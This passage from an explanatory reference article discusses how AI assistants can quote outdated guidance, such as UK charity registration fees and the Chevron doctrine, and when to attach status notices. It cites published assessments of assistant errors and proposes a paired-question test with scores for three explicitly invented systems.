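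Partial changes are harder to handle because the rest of the document is often still right. The old and current versions of *Set up a charity* both contain this sentence about charitable incorporated organisations: "You do not need to register with Companies House". A notice that the old guide is out of date would mislead someone who wanted only that sentence. The system should quote it from the current version, without a notice.

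The current guide no longer includes the fee sentence, but that doesn't mean registration is now free. The BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of mistakes found in their study of AI assistants, lists a similar error. Czech law neither permits nor prohibits surrogacy, but Perplexity presented it as completely banned.

A difference in wording can also look like a change in the rule. In the old guide's overview, charities must register if their income is "over £5,000", while the current guide has "at least £5,000". But the old guide also uses "at least" further down, so "over" was probably imprecise. Comparing versions is a good way to find possible changes, but a system shouldn't write a notice on that evidence alone.

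### Old uploads and copied quotations

When a user uploads an old guide and asks about the fee, they may want the fee in the guide or the current one. A short answer can give both: "Your guide gives £40 for postal registration. The fee is now £124."

Developers make this harder when they tell a model to follow whatever document it receives. In the medical tests by Ahmed and colleagues, such an instruction made two small models abandon far more correct answers. A better instruction would tell the model to rely on the uploaded document for its wording, but to check whether it is still current before using it to describe the present.

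A historian working through a 1984 opinion needs only one notice that it is out of date, when the opinion first comes up, rather than one under every quotation. The system should give another if the historian asks about the present or starts drafting something for other people. If a user has said "use only this document", the system should still add one sentence about the document's status, since the user may not know it is old.

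Quoting a complete sentence such as "It costs £40." is risky because someone can paste it into an email, where it will look current. Quoting less and putting the date in the same sentence makes this harder, as in *Until 30 April 2024, the postal fee was "£40"*. But a figure alone is poor evidence in a dispute, where the reader needs the full sentence and its source. If the product has a copy button, the software can add the notice to the copied text, much as American legal citations include "rev'd" when a decision has been reversed.

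Words such as "currently" and "new" need particular care. An article by the law firm Wrigleys on the May 2024 increase gave the price of incorporating a company online as "£50 (currently £12)". Neither price is right any more, and quoting the line without its date would make £12 look like today's price.

### How this compares with published guidance

The BBC and EBU toolkit separates outdated statements, which "may have been true in the past but no longer are", from outdated sources. In May 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot both named Francis as pope, although the source ChatGPT cited had the news of Leo XIV. Copilot also said NATO had 30 members, accurately citing a 2023 news story, but the alliance had grown to 32 by 2024. Copilot needed to check whether the figure was still current. Even without that check, a dated attribution would have helped: "In 2023, CBC reported that NATO had 30 members."

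The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* counts an old source as a fault only when its age makes it "unsuitable for answering the question". Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a page from 2006. That page would be a good source for a question about 2006, so citing it in that case would not be a fault under the toolkit's definition.

For direct quotes, the toolkit requires the exact words in the same order, clearly marked as a quotation. In one of its examples of an altered quote, Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau describes a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." The journalist who checked ChatGPT's answer noted that several news outlets had reported Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, which is probably where ChatGPT got the phrase.

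An exact quotation from a lapsed fee list would meet all of these requirements. It would fail only under the toolkit's headings for outdated statements or missing context, so anyone using the toolkit as a checklist has to apply those headings to quotations too. The toolkit has no heading for unnecessary warnings, although it calls for "the appropriate level of uncertainty".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists ways to reduce the impact of errors, including "expressing uncertainty" and "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions". A status notice is closer to the second. The advice applies to errors of every kind, so a developer would still need a specific rule for dated sources.

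Testing of the UK government's own chatbot supports putting the notice next to the quotation. *New GOV.UK chatbot* describes how the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested it on tax. GOV.UK's tests had found 90% accuracy across all topics, but LITRG's smaller set of tax questions suggested a lower figure. One answer, about the winter fuel payment charge, opened with a line that sounded definitive and only later advised checking a £35,000 income threshold. LITRG saw "a real risk" that people would stop reading after the opening line.

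Whether a rule applies can depend on place as well as date. The Open Data Institute found that the open model Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. A notice about a UK rule may therefore have to name the part of the country where the rule has changed.

### A test with paired questions

The test and scores proposed here are also this reference's own synthesis. They adapt Ahmed and colleagues' paired prompts, which differed only in the question's date. Each pair has one question about the past and one about the present, and the rule has changed in half the pairs.

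| Rule | Question about the past | Question about the present |
|---|---|---|
| Postal registration fee (changed) | What price did the old charity guide give? £40, notice due | What does it cost now? £124, no notice |
| Unclear statutes (changed) | What test did *Chevron* set? Whether the agency's reading was permissible, notice due | What do judges do now? Use their own judgment, no notice |
| Charitable incorporated organisations (unchanged) | Did the old guide tell them to register with Companies House? No, no notice | Do they have to register there now? No, no notice |

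The unchanged pairs test for systems that treat every old text as lapsed. Each question should run at least twice, once with only the old text in the search results and once with the current text as well. The set also needs some uploads and some texts whose status nobody can establish. For the latter, the right answer is that the status is unconfirmed, and a firm "out of date" or "still current" counts as a mistake.

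The rules covered by the test will change again, so Ahmed and colleagues keep each version of their question set fixed and put later changes into a new version. Markers also need precise instructions. In Ahmed and colleagues' work, two people labelled 200 answers as current, outdated or unclear, and at first they agreed on only 76%. Software can check exact quotations and dates, which leaves fewer judgments for people to make.

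Five scores cover the task:

- Exact quotation is the share of questions about the past for which every quoted word matches the right version.
- Notices given when due is the share of questions calling for superseded words that get a notice.
- False notices is the share of all other questions that get one anyway, so a lower score is better.
- Correct scope is the share of questions calling for a notice that get one naming the right passage, end date and replacement, and the right place if the rule differs by region.
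- Correct current answer is the share of questions about the present that the system answers correctly.

The table applies them to three invented systems and 20 pairs of questions. Ten of the 40 questions need a notice. One system never warns readers, one adds "This information may be out of date" to every answer, and one checks a status record first.

| Score | Out of | Never warns | Always warns | Checks status |
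|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 20 | 19 (95%) | 19 (95%) | 18 (90%) |
| Notices given when due | 10 | 0 (0%) | 10 (100%) | 9 (90%) |
| False notices | 30 | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) | 3 (10%) |
| Correct scope | 10 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 8 (80%) |
| Correct current answer | 20 | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) |

### Why warning every time scores badly

The system that always warns gets a perfect score for giving notices when they are due, but its notices don't help readers tell which answers need one. Only 10 of the 40 questions call for a notice, so any given warning has a one-in-four chance of being needed. A company that published only the perfect score would hide this and look very careful. When the third system gives a notice, it is right 9 times out of 12, and only one of its 28 answers without a notice should have had one.

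A simple subtraction makes the difference clear:

gap = notices given when due − false notices

The gap is 0 points for both the system that never warns (0% − 0%) and the system that always warns (100% − 100%), and 80 points for the system that checks status. The constant warning also gets no credit for scope, because it gives neither an end date nor a replacement, and it does not correct the six wrong answers about the present.

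A needless notice takes a few seconds to read, while a missing one may lose someone money or a court case. That difference can justify constant warnings over silence, but it has to be large to justify them over checking each source's status. Suppose a missed notice counts as ten points and a false one as one. Never warning then scores 100 points (10 missed notices), always warning scores 30 (30 false ones), and checking status scores 13 (one missed and three false). Always warning beats checking status only if one missed notice is worse than 27 false ones.

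That calculation overstates the value of constant warnings because it assumes that people keep reading them, but the students in the app-store experiment heeded theirs less over time.
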